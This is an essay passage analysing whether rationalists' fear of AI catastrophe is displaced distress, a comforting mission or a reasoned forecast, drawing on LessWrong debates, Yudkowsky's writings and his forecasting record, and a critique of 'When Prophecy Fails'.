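The fullest account of displacement comes from Michael Smith, who writes on LessWrong as Valentine. He had already been trying to save the world for about ten years when he co-founded CFAR, one of the movement's institutions, in 2012. He left in 2018. Two years later he decided that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and in November 2022 he published a post called "Here's the exit" for readers who wanted to stop doing the same.

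He thinks people become addicted when they cannot bear a sensation and find a way to cope with it that doesn't address its cause. Someone who feels inadequate may drink to numb the feeling, but it returns when the drink wears off. He thinks rationalists use thinking in the same way.

The loop begins with a bodily pain or fear that has nothing to do with AI. Intense thinking numbs it, because someone absorbed in an argument stops noticing what their body feels. Some of the fear still gets through, and the person takes it to be about something outside them. AI fits well because it is a large enough threat to explain any amount of dread and complicated enough to think about endlessly. But thinking about everyone's death sets off the fight-or-flight response, with its pounding heart and heightened senses. This adds to the sensation the person was trying to escape, so they have to think harder.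 It also makes the danger seem more real, because their body is reacting as if the danger were present.

He thinks the same thing happens between people. When one person is alarmed, others become alarmed too, and the ideas that frighten people most keep their attention. A problem keeps their attention best when it always looks barely solvable and there are regular setbacks.

Valentine recommends interrupting the loop in small steps. When thoughts about AI come up, the person should pause, feel their feet, breathe for a few seconds and then carry on. With practice, they can stay with the original fear for longer and stop needing to avoid it by thinking. He also offers a test, which is that anyone whose emergency response is running over a matter that the next few minutes won't decide is misperceiving reality. This is good advice about adrenaline, but it proves less than he wants, because people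 can have an emergency response too early to something real, as students do when their hearts pound the night before an exam.

He says repeatedly that AI may be a real danger and that the arguments for this may be correct. But he holds that people caught in the loop cannot see the danger clearly, and that their efforts to deal with it make matters worse. This goes much further than claiming that the loop exists, and he supports it mostly with his own experience. In a follow-up post from December 2022, *Slack matters more than any outcome*, he accepts that addictions can drive people to achieve things they otherwise wouldn't. He asks why seeing clearly that a task was worthwhile would not be enough to make them do it. He would rather people had more spare room in their lives, even if some worthwhile things went undone.

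Valentine has no figures for how common the loop is, but he has seen it in many rationalists and believes their culture encourages it, as the wider culture encourages drinking. Some readers recognised themselves in the post, and others said their minds did not work like that. He weakened his case by telling readers that the need to ask "what about the real AI problem?" comes from the addiction. This treats a sensible question as a symptom, so no objection from a frightened reader could count against him.

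Displacement can also take a simpler form, without any numbing. A LessWrong user described two people who despaired about the environment and who, in the user's opinion, had ordinary anxiety or something like it. Their lives were going fairly well, so they had no obvious reason to feel terrible. The destruction of the planet gave them one, and it let them see themselves as caring rather than ill. It also kept them from seeking help for their actual problem.

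Both forms of the claim predict that the distress came before the interest in AI, that therapy for the distress would make people less preoccupied with AI even without a new argument, and that a person who stops believing in one catastrophe will soon be just as frightened of another. *Varieties of doom* describes something close to the last prediction. It divides "doom" into a set of overlapping outcomes. According to the essay, people who stop believing in one outcome move their anxiety to the one before it, and this is much of the reason discussion so rarely changes anyone's mind.

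Moving on to the next danger can be reasonable, though. If someone sees four independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 34%. If an argument rules one out, that chance falls to about 27%, and the person's worry should fall by roughly a fifth. Real dangers overlap, which changes the figures, but ruling one out should still lower the total unless the others already covered it completely. If the worry is displaced, it should not fall at all. To detect displacement, a researcher would therefore have to check whether people stay exactly as afraid after each point they concede, since some fear of the remaining dangers would be reasonable anyway.

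### Relief from a mission

Valentine remembers that everything felt "epic" during his years at CFAR. Even the way the staff dealt with garbage at workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive the next few decades. Ordinary chores became important because they were connected to the largest stakes he could imagine, which is a different kind of relief than numbing a pain. On other days he collapsed and wondered whether he was even relevant.

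Simple arithmetic shows how large those stakes can become. Suppose a career in AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving eight lives, and a good surgeon can easily save more. But if ten million billion people could live in the future, the same reduction is worth ten million lives. Most people know that almost everyone will forget them within a few generations, but someone who accepts this calculation can believe that their work will matter for as long as people exist.

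Watkins's essay on Yudkowsky makes a related argument, treating the apocalypse as a way of giving meaning to death. According to terror management theory, people defend their worldviews more strongly when reminded that they will die. Two LessWrong users have written about their own fear of death. One spent their teens and twenties expecting nuclear war or environmental collapse, long before AI seemed worth worrying about, and eventually concluded that it all came from not wanting to die. The other understood at the age of five what death meant, and for years could fend off the horror only by distraction. Much later, this person began trying to do something about death, but by then the worst of the horror had already passed because they had learned to choose not to think about it.

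Emmett Rensin's *We Want AI to Kill Us All* (2026), an essay in the religion and politics magazine ARC, gives a much darker reading. Rensin thinks that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that people want it to. He starts from three theories of suicide that Freud proposed between 1917 and 1923. In the first, a person turns on themselves the hostility they feel towards someone else. In the second, they long to return to the state before life began. In the third, they kill themselves as punishment for failing to satisfy their conscience. Rensin sees this punishing conscience in the idea of a superintelligence that looks down on humanity without sentiment, sees how wicked people are and kills them because it must. Earlier generations imagined God or aliens in this role.

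He concludes that the AI people really dread and desire is an aligned one, because it would understand their values and judge them accordingly, whereas a misaligned system might help them do wrong. He adds a later psychoanalytic idea that a suicidal person is imagining a rebirth into a better life. On this view, people in despair may become serene once they have decided to die, because they expect to leave a fallen world behind. He hears the same swing between bliss and oblivion in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once called the best outcome of AI unbelievably good and the worst "lights out for all of us".

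The essay describes a real pleasure that people take in imagining the end of the world, but its theory is almost impossible to test. People saying that they do not want to die would not count against it, since Rensin notes that people usually deny such fantasies. Nor would a campaign to stop AI, since he compares promises to slow AI down to a drinker's promise to cut back. Someone who sincerely thought that both of Altman's outcomes were possible would describe them just as he does. Rensin also writes about "we" and about Silicon Valley, without mentioning rationalists. If everybody has the wish, it cannot explain why rationalists think about extinction so much more than their neighbours do.

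His reading also differs from the mission idea because he thinks people find relief in the prospect of the end, rather than in the work of preventing it. People with a mission should want governments to agree on an effective ban on superintelligence, at least until it leaves them with nothing to do, while people who secretly longed for judgement should find reasons to oppose the ban or let it fail. The best-known rationalist has spent recent years asking for a ban, which fits the mission idea much better.

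If the relief comes from the mission, it should depend mostly on whether a person has a role in that mission. Among people with the same p(doom), those who work on AI safety should be less distressed than those who believe in the danger but cannot help. Someone who loses a job in the field should feel worse even if their forecast stays the same. Brennan's account of the high-control groups offers some support, since it describes people who lacked the skills for AI safety and blamed their own minds for it. But losing a job upsets people in every profession, so a fair test would have to compare AI safety researchers who lose their jobs with people who lose other jobs they love. This explanation also doesn't cover the many rationalists who have no role in AI safety and aren't looking for one.

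A mission also needs some chance of success, so the comfort of having one can conflict with the comfort of certainty. A person whose p(doom) rises from 50% to 99.5% becomes more certain about the future but loses most of the reason to work on it. If that person becomes calmer, the comfort comes from certainty, but if they fall into despair, they were probably relying on the mission. Some people keep a sense of purpose even in a hopeless cause, and the call to "die with dignity" seems meant for them.

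### How members should react to good news

Suppose researchers proved, to everyone's satisfaction, that AI could never cause a catastrophe. Rationalists who get relief from their method of reasoning would revise their estimate and move on to another question. Those who need certainty would be content, because being sure of safety would end their uncertainty as well as being sure of doom. Those whose fear of AI is displaced distress would feel better for a few days, then start to worry about pandemics or their health. Those who depend on the mission of preventing an AI catastrophe would be glad for humanity, but many would also feel bereaved, and some might look for a mistake in the proof.

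The ordinary alternative to all of these explanations is that people are afraid because they think they are in danger. If so, their fear should rise and fall with p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It should follow bad news about AI rather than precede it, and proof that there is no danger should end it permanently. Ordinary fear can also explain why people spend so much time on the subject, since people who thought a disease might kill their children would also spend hours reading about it.

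Smaller changes, good and bad, happen all the time, as members revise their forecasts, win or lose grants, start therapy or leave the field. A researcher could ask a few hundred members every month for their p(doom), their level of anxiety, how many hours they had spent thinking about AI, and whether they had work they believed would help. If the thinking comes from displaced distress, anxiety should rise before the hours do, even when nothing has happened in AI, whereas if it comes from ordinary fear, the news should come first. One person's memories can't establish that order, because people looking back on a frightening year tend to make it fit the explanation they now accept.

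## Replies from inside the community

Valentine published "Here's the exit" on LessWrong, where the people he was describing could answer him. Many did, and other members have since written about how they live with the expectation of catastrophe. Their replies bear on two factual questions: how many people are caught in the loop he described, and whether believing in AI risk makes anyone calmer. Both are separate from the question of what a belief's motives can show about its truth.

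### The argument over "Here's the exit"

Some readers recognised themselves in the post. One said that brooding over AI strategy had been a form of escapism, and that learning to do without it had been a key step towards making progress on the problem. This reader would once have found the post frightening, because they had felt socially secure only as someone who brooded like this. Examining their feelings had seldom helped. They got better by becoming more secure in other parts of life, noticing that their general strategy was hurting them, and adopting some strict rules.

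Another reader had friends who said the world was ending whenever a new AI model came out. They tried to outdo one another, since being more worried implied being cleverer and better at spotting danger. The coping claim leaves out that people who win respect by being alarmed have a reason to stay alarmed, even if it calms nobody.

Other readers did not recognize themselves in the post. One wrote that their inner experience was "not even a little" like this, and that they still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. A second agreed, and added that stories about saving the world had never appealed to them. They would much rather explore new frontiers and were disappointed that the world had not turned out that way. Valentine replied that he had not written the post for them, and that he expected the same was true of many readers on the site, perhaps most.

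That reply is a large concession, because if most LessWrong users are outside the loop, the theory cannot explain why the community as a whole takes AI risk seriously. But the post also said that truly facing the danger "isn't what LW is actually about", which is a claim about the whole site. The narrower claim, that only some users are in the loop, has better support. People who deny being in the loop could be mistaken, since on Valentine's theory the thinking hides the feeling from them. A pounding heart or months of dread are hard to overlook, though, so their denials are some evidence that they are not in it.

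The LessWrong user gjm objected to this generalisation from some people to everyone. He thought it very plausible that some people's terror about AI comes from a pain unrelated to AI, and he would have welcomed a post that said so, gave reasons, and helped readers find out whether they were among them. Instead, Valentine had written that anyone terrified of the end of the world must be living in an illusion. Another critic called this the typical mind fallacy, the mistake of assuming that other minds work like one's own, and compared Valentine to a colour-blind man who doesn't know there are colours he can't see. A third pointed out that the same essay could be used to tell a Red Sox fan that he was addicted to suffering and should stop caring about baseball. If the diagnosis fits anyone who cares strongly about anything, it gives no special reason to suspect people who worry about AI.

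One reader asked Valentine how to tell the two kinds of people apart. The reader said that a faster heartbeat at the thought of AI would not be enough, but that with a dozen such signs, members could check themselves and produce some population statistics. Another commenter said that the people whose lives had fallen apart in Anna Salamon's account of taking AI seriously seemed to be in the loop. This example does not provide a test, and people's lives can also fall apart because they have learned something terrible.

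Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, accepted much more of the post. He agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often go wrong, and that many rationalists live in a state of emergency that spoils their long-term judgement. He had used Valentine's advice about noticing the body to calm his annoyance at the post. But he rejected the strict choice between leaving the game and playing on, or between being sober and being drunk. He thought people still struggling with their emotions had probably done almost all the good and important work in history. He also thought that "heal your trauma first" could take over a mind in the same way as "control every variable or AI will go badly", because each requires one thing to come before everything else. This had happened to one commenter, who had also seen it happen to several friends.

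Valentine replied that people first had to deal with the particular pain behind the loop, not heal every trauma, because until then everything they did would partly serve to distract them from that pain. He saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk before doing so. Ngo disagreed with this narrower claim too. Neither had data, but Ngo's guess is easier to believe, since plenty of surgeons and soldiers do useful work while frightened. A reader suggested giving the same research problem to two groups, one in "doom mode" and one in "sober mode", to see which got further. The experiment could show whether fear damages the work, but not whether people took up the work to escape something else.

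One reader offered a counterexample to Valentine's rule that an emergency response is a misperception unless the next few minutes matter. Someone is locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and each attempt takes a second. Trying all 100,000 combinations would take nearly 28 hours, and finding the right one would take about 14 on average. No particular minute is decisive, yet the danger is real and the prisoner should start at once. Another reader replied that a pounding heart would not help the prisoner turn the dials. Both are right, and together they suggest a better rule than Valentine's, which is that panic can be a poor response to a danger that the frightened person has perceived correctly.

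One commenter set up a poll asking whether readers' experience resonated with what they thought Valentine was describing. Each possible answer was a separate comment, and people voted by clicking "agree". The commenter asked them not to click "disagree", so that the number of voters on each comment would be the count for that answer.

Such a poll is weak evidence of how common the loop is, because people chose whether to vote. Suppose 1,000 people read the post and 200 of them are in the loop. If 30% of those 200 vote, but only 5% of the other 800 do, the poll will show 60 people saying yes and 40 saying no. A casual reader would conclude that most of the community was in the loop, when the true share was one in five. The bias could also run the other way, if people who recognised themselves were too ashamed to vote and people who were annoyed rushed to do so. The question was also loose,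 since someone with an ordinary fear of AI could say that the description of fear resonated with them without having any older pain to escape.

### Yudkowsky on staying sane

One reader told Valentine that they would rather go insane than slightly increase existential risk. Valentine answered that this was not the real choice, because people who sacrifice their sanity get only what looks to them like a small reduction in risk, and each such trade makes them worse at judging what is real.

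Yudkowsky also sees no use in going mad, but he thinks a person can simply choose not to. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, from late 2025, expands on his remark at that year's Solstice that going insane over the end of the world is a skill issue. Journalists often ask him how he is coping, and he usually says that he greatly dislikes drama and remembers that it's not about him. Raymond Arnold, who founded the Solstice, asked for a longer answer, and Yudkowsky gave one, warning repeatedly that it would probably help nobody.

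His oldest method comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad as doom approaches is a cliché, and he does not want to be one. He says he began thinking this way at about nine, when he decided not to grow up like Raistlin Majere, a bitter and gifted wizard in a series of fantasy novels. He suspects that many journalists want him to play a tortured soul because it would make an easy story.

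Yudkowsky also refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. As a teenager he tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now considers a mistake. He reviewed his errors and put some of the lessons into the Sequences, but he did not make a show of remorse. He thinks the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was trying to make nuclear weapons about himself, and he sides with President Truman, who was disgusted when Oppenheimer came to him full of guilt about the atomic bomb.

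Finally, he decides to stay sane, which he compares to getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he does not have to deceive himself about how likely he is to get up. He thinks some kinds of madness work similarly, and that people who keep telling themselves anyone would break down in their position are making a plan to break down. He chooses not to make that plan. He does not think this applies to everything, since a burnt hand hurts regardless of what the person expects, and someone whose brain is short of a neurotransmitter may need medication.

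None of these methods changes the forecast. Yudkowsky insists on keeping questions of fact apart from the question of what it would be useful to believe. If his account of himself is accurate, he would use the same methods if he thought the danger was small. He says he acquired the habit behind the calm he reports years before he wrote anything about superintelligence, which is evidence against the natural reading that he takes comfort from being nearly certain of doom. But that evidence is only his memory of being nine, and he has an obvious interest in not seeming tortured.

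A critic could still find a wish for control in the essay, which describes someone who treats his own mind as a manuscript to edit. This reading is fair, and it supports the broad idea that rationalists use mental techniques to master their feelings, but not the claim that they believe in extinction for comfort, because he is controlling his own behaviour and can do that without believing in an apocalypse.

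Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong writer, thought Yudkowsky's essay explained how to avoid obviously crazy behaviour but left out the harder half of the problem, which is knowing what to do instead. In his view, the end of the world is so unlike anything people have prepared for that they may not know what sane behaviour would be. For example, someone whose life has meaning because they hope to leave a mark on the world will not know what to do if the world is going to end.

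The reply was "Stay still, die quietly." This was meant as a base plan, already better than going crazy, and anyone who thought of a better one could switch to it. It is a sensible way to avoid harm, since a frightened person who does nothing for an afternoon has at least not made things worse. But it does not answer Sotala, who asked what would make a life worth living under those conditions. Another commenter set a higher standard for sanity, which was to take in all the available information and keep acting sensibly on it. By that standard, contempt for journalists may be a mistake, since a reporter who asks how he is coping might give him a chance to explain the danger.

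Arnold had the most practical response. He had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about existential risk, and it had helped him to hear that he could simply stop. The relief he describes came from dropping the melodrama while keeping the belief. If the melodrama had been the belief's main reward, he should have lost interest in AI once he dropped it, but he went on organising events about AI.

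### Belief as a cause of distress

Members often reply that the coping claim reverses cause and effect. They say they were reasonably content until they followed an argument to a conclusion that made them miserable. Salamon's "Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles" (2020) supports them, because the people she observed lost comforts rather than gaining them. They lost small pleasures such as an occasional hot cocoa, and some stopped believing that they were entitled to free time or a full night's sleep.

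Ruby (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, compares the feeling of facing doom to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that the patient is everyone, including oneself. Ruby grew up religious, believing in an immortal soul, then lost that faith and came to expect technology to let people live for thousands of years. A speech at Ruby's wedding in 2015 described a future in which dances never had to end. By the time of the guide, Ruby thought everyone would probably die within a decade or two, and had a baby daughter who might not live to be a teenager.

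This history is hard to reconcile with the coping claim. If Ruby held any belief about the future because it was comforting, it was most likely the immortal soul or the endless dance. Fear of AI ended Ruby's belief in the endless dance, which someone choosing beliefs for comfort would have kept.

Worry about AI may strain even people who seem unaffected by it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who credits Yudkowsky and others like him with first making him worry about AI, does not think of himself as very troubled by it from day to day. But he writes in "Deep atheism and AI risk" that when he talks to people who are not worried, he sometimes starts to see the world as they do, and feels himself let go of a tension he had not known he was carrying.

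Carlsmith also corrects Gendlin's line that people can stand what is true because they are already enduring it. A patient with an undiagnosed cancer is already enduring the cancer, but not the knowledge of it. Knowledge can do its own harm, and Carlsmith notes that it has broken some people. Members who recite Gendlin to reassure the newly frightened are therefore promising something they don't know to be true.

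These accounts make it very hard to believe one version of the coping claim, that people come to expect extinction and are happier for it. They do not rule out the loop Valentine described, which is supposed to make people miserable. A belief can cause distress overall and still meet a need, including one it helped to create. Suppose someone's distress averages 4 out of 10 before they read about AI and 7 afterwards. The belief has made them worse off, but if an hour of thinking about AI lowers their distress to 5 for the evening, they will want another hour tomorrow. Cigarettes work in much the same way, since each one relieves a craving that earlier ones produced.

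Evidence that people felt bad after they began to believe in the danger has to be compared with how they would have felt otherwise, and few of the stories allow that comparison. One commenter on Ruby's guide had panic attacks for months after first feeling, at 35, that they might die soon. Illness and news about AI had come at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Another reader came to LessWrong when their life was already going badly and suffered serious distress fixed on ideas they found there. They did not blame the community, but thought that some of its ideas could tip a person in that state into a psychotic breakdown. This account fits the simplest form of displacement, in which a person's old distress attaches to a new object, but it also fits someone who was already unhappy and then heard bad news.

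### Advice for frightened members

The community has written a lot of advice for people in this state, much of it since the spring of 2022, when Yudkowsky announced that humanity would probably fail and AI companies released several striking models. In the first guide, published that April, Ruby told readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and not do anything rash. The longer 2025 guide acknowledges that this was not a full answer.

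Ruby mainly argues that almost any emotion is tolerable and that fighting one makes it worse. Ruby borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches patients to make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value. A person can grieve for the world and enjoy a good meal at the same time. In Ruby's view, the only legitimate ways to change a feeling are to make one's beliefs more accurate or to change what caused it. Ruby rejects believing something more pleasant, as well as escaping into distractions that make the problem harder to deal with.

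A rule against self-deception would be strange in a community that used its beliefs to calm itself, though a community can forbid self-deception and still practise it. Ruby chooses to be what the guide calls a "Looker", someone who probably looks at the doom more than is good for them. The stated reason is that nearly everyone else looks too little.

A commenter thought that this kind of looking could resemble obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone may keep explaining the danger to themselves in slightly different words, hoping to feel better this time, or perform mental rituals to make sure they still believe the risk is high. The standard treatment for the disorder is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what they dread without performing the ritual that usually relieves them. Ruby had also recommended it, as practice in facing the feelings of doom. The commenter proposed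 the opposite exposure, in which the person spends one to five minutes in private making the best case that p(doom) is close to zero and that they had been mistaken.

That exercise could also roughly test the coping claim. People who hold the belief only because of the evidence should find it pleasant or dull, while people who depend on the belief should become uneasy. Unease would not be conclusive, however, since a conscientious person may also feel guilty about pretending that a real danger has gone away.

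Some advice is about responsibility. A contributor to the effective altruists' forum described an impulse to keep the urgency of existential risk in mind at all times, in the hope that refusing to live normally would somehow help, and called that hope extremely delusional. The writer still works against the danger, but as one of many people making a small contribution, any of whom could do their part and still see the world end. Constant worry can give people a false sense of control when they feel that it is holding off the disaster. The contributor reports having felt this, and kept the belief about AI after giving it up.

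### What members concede

Ruby concedes more to the critics than most who reply to them. People often prefer a definite bad outcome to an uncertain one that is less bad, and Ruby feels tempted for this reason to raise p(doom) and end the uncertainty. Bad news also hurts less when there is little hope left to lose, and someone who gives humanity a 3% chance of survival has much less to lose than someone who gives it 50%. So a person could drift towards despair to avoid disappointment, without noticing that the evidence had not changed. Ruby tries to resist this by staying calibrated, and puts the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5%. Outsiders cannot tell from those figures how well Ruby is resisting.

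The guide also admits that depression makes every prediction gloomier and that giving up would feel worse than fighting, which supports the idea that people find relief in a mission. Ruby recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success, and suspects that some who give humanity a 3% chance are quietly treating it as much higher. On this account, the self-deception that keeps people going makes them too hopeful, the opposite of what critics usually allege.

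A reader of Yudkowsky's "die with dignity" post described a different kind of relief. This reader did not share his confidence that humanity would fail, but thought it healthy to stop needing to believe in success. The reader compared the change to falling out of an illusion and finding solid ground, which was a more joyful place to live. Most of the responses that people remember from that spring are panicked, but this reader found the post comforting. The comfort came from dropping an obligation to be hopeful, and the reader was as uncertain about the future as before.

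In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith (2024) concedes that the distrust behind much thinking about AI risk can turn into a wish to control everything. He borrows "yang" from Chinese thought to mean acting and controlling, and "yin" to mean receiving and letting go. He calls the distrust "deep atheism", and it goes beyond disbelief in God. On this view, nature is indifferent to people and greater intelligence does not make a mind good, so neither will make the future go well.

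Giving up control is reasonable only if something else can be trusted to produce a good result, and a deep atheist trusts very little. Most possible arrangements of matter have no value, good or bad, so a future that nobody steers will probably have none either. Competition does not help, because it rewards whoever gives up other values for power. So someone with the right values must be in charge, and each person has most reason to trust their own.

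Carlsmith finds this pattern in the community's best-loved writing. In the EA Forum version of his essay, he discusses Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", which uses an ancient god as a symbol of competition that erodes everything people care about. Alexander's remedy is to put a "Gardener" in charge of the universe to protect human values, although he admits that anyone who centralises power risks getting a Stalin. Carlsmith points out that the AI Yudkowsky fears reasons the same way, since it wants to rule the universe because it cannot trust anyone else to pursue its goals. He shares much of the worry about AI, but he wants people who hold it to be as wary of their own wish for control as of the AI's.

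Carlsmith concedes that a wish for control runs through the worldview, but not that the worldview satisfies that wish. He is writing about power rather than calm, and he finds the vigilance of Yudkowsky's fictional heroes grinding and tiring to read about. He also starts with beliefs about nature and intelligence and shows how they lead people to want control, whereas critics who make the coping claim start with a need for control and try to use it to explain the beliefs.

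Carlsmith comes close to the critics on one point. Yudkowsky, whose parents were Orthodox Jews, has written that rejecting their religion broke his "core emotional trust" in the sanity of the people around him, and that nobody starts growing as a rationalist until that trust is broken. Carlsmith objects that how far to trust one's parents or society depends on the evidence, and that a perfectly rational person might find them reliable. If Yudkowsky remembers correctly, he felt unsafe before he had a theory to explain why everyone is unsafe. The coping claim would predict this, though a child who discovers that adults can be badly wrong has also learned something true.

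The wish for control may explain the movement's preference for sweeping solutions better than it explains the fear. In an October 2024 lecture at Stanford (transcript on the EA Forum), Carlsmith told students that they did not need much philosophy to be concerned about AI killing everyone. Religious people can object to that outcome as strongly as atheists, and so can a solipsist, who believes nobody else exists but would still rather not die.

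## Whether its statements about the future behave like prophecies or forecasts

People who compare the rationalists to a religion call the warning about AI a prophecy, while most members would call it a forecast. "AI will probably kill everyone" could be either, depending on how people treat the statement afterwards. Forecasters say what would show them to be wrong, then revise the forecast as evidence arrives or let others score it. Believers in a prophecy keep believing whatever happens, because they can always explain the outcome, and they are expected to live differently because of it.

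The warning about AI comes with a moral call. When Alexander was making grants for AI work, he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than better-connected groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". But a moral call alone doesn't make a prediction a prophecy. A doctor who tells a smoker to stop also combines a prediction with a call to live differently. It matters more whether anything could count against the prediction.

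### The flood that never came

The classic account of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the group the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world.

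According to the book, followers who had avoided attention began seeking it and preached harder. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who have given up a job for a prediction find it painful to admit the prediction was false, and each new convert makes it feel a little truer. If this is how believers normally behave, observers should be suspicious of a movement that grows after its leader's predictions fail.

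In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time, and found that the group had preached for months before the date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that apparently none printed it, but the magazine Roundhouse did that September. The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first expected, she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, and the book presents this as vigorous recruiting.

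The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead gave him a speech about keeping faith. Riecken then came back and said his doubts were gone, and Martin wrote the message about the light only after that. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials for a member she disliked.

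The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She taught new students for decades, but never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew this. The notes strongly support him on the early preaching and on Riecken's interference. His case that belief collapsed is good but less complete, because he accepts that belief lasted a few days and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. Kelly counts Martin's remark to the editor as a recantation, but she could also have been trying to save the prophecy by reinterpreting it, as Laughead tried to do when he suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted.

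Studies of other groups give little support to Festinger's claim that believers preach more after a prophecy fails. A Pentecostal group did not start preaching more when the apocalypse it predicted didn't happen, and Jehovah's Witnesses preached less after their failed dates. Some scholars of new religions still hold that most groups survive such failures. Kelly answers that survivors are easier to find than groups that have vanished. He says that of the five groups one influential review cited as survivors, two fell apart at once, a third lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth.

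Two more modest claims remain usable. People can explain away a failure for a while, especially if someone they respect encourages them. They can also give up a date and keep the outlook that produced it, as Martin and the Laugheads did when they went on studying messages from aliens. But there is no good reason to expect believers to preach harder after a failure, so the rationalists' growth is not a recognised sign of a failed prophecy. The rationalists also have their own use of the book to correct. A LessWrong post that shares its title with Kelly's paper, *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, points out that Yudkowsky relied on the book in an essay arguing that doubters leave a group first after a setback, so that those who stay are more extreme.

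### Yudkowsky's predictions

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), is the best-known case against Yudkowsky's record. It starts with an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about 20. The essay predicted that nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010" and that people would almost certainly misuse it, probably causing extinction. Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence first because he thought nothing else could prevent this. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute began designing a programming language for the project, but neither the AI nor the nanotechnology arrived.

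Yudkowsky has disowned these views. His website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In a 2021 essay in dialogue form, he brought up "a certain teenaged futurist" who had expected superintelligence in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. He said the futurist had not yet learned to spread his probability over many years, but gave him some credit for being wrong so plainly that he could notice it. Defenders add that the 2001 date was presented as only a guess that depended on funding.

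Yudkowsky behaved like a forecaster in giving up his date. But Garfinkel complains that he has never publicly worked out what the failure of his first warning about extinction implies for his second. Martin gave up her date too, so lower confidence in the next prediction would be a better sign of learning. Yudkowsky recalls that his p(doom) was around 50% in the early 2010s, and it has since risen to almost 100%.

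Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson is harder to score. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself and soon outgrow everyone. He thought this would take little computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thinks AI has since developed more as Hanson would have expected, because it has needed enormous amounts of both. But Hanson also expected progress to require many specialised systems. According to Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a machine-compiled list of his predictions, Yudkowsky considers himself vindicated because a single general system, GPT-3, could do so many different things. Each man was right about something important. The runaway improvement they debated has not happened, but nobody set a date by which it had to.

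Yudkowsky's later mistakes about AI's abilities were underestimates. In 2008 he wrote that he was no fan of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In 2016 he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and GPT-4 was later more capable than he had thought its method could produce. He admitted both errors, and after GPT-4 he said he should expect further corrections in the same direction.

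Yudkowsky did better in 2021, when he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded their chances that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally on the question should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is a small success, since a person who says 16% still thinks the event is unlikely.

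Garfinkel acknowledges that he selected examples that reflect badly on Yudkowsky, so his list can show that Yudkowsky makes confident mistakes, but not how often. In a comment, Richard Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who does original work, and thought others look better mainly because they never made bold predictions. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought Yudkowsky's skill at finding the right questions mattered more.

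The figure matters to people deciding what to do. Another commenter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, gave the example of preventing an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone, which saves humanity only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% should therefore value the work at half of what it would be worth if AI were safe, and someone at 99.5% at one two-hundredth. A donor who accepted Yudkowsky's confidence along with his ideas might stop funding vaccines.

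### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022 is the closest thing in his record to a prophecy. It said that MIRI had not solved the problem of aligning AI, that humanity wasn't going to solve it "or even try very hard", and that survival was out of reach, so people should help humanity die with more dignity. He measured dignity by how many times the odds of survival double, so raising humanity's chances from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as raising them from 1% to 2%. This gave readers a reason to keep working when success seemed almost impossible.

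The post made a strong moral call but gave no date and said very little that anyone could check. Yudkowsky didn't say how many researchers or how much money would count as trying, so "try very hard" was not a testable prediction. The post also contained few arguments, yet it alarmed many readers. Garfinkel wrote in the comments on his own post that nobody else could have had such an effect with a similar piece, and he took this as evidence that people were deferring to Yudkowsky rather than weighing his reasons. This part of the record best fits charismatic authority.

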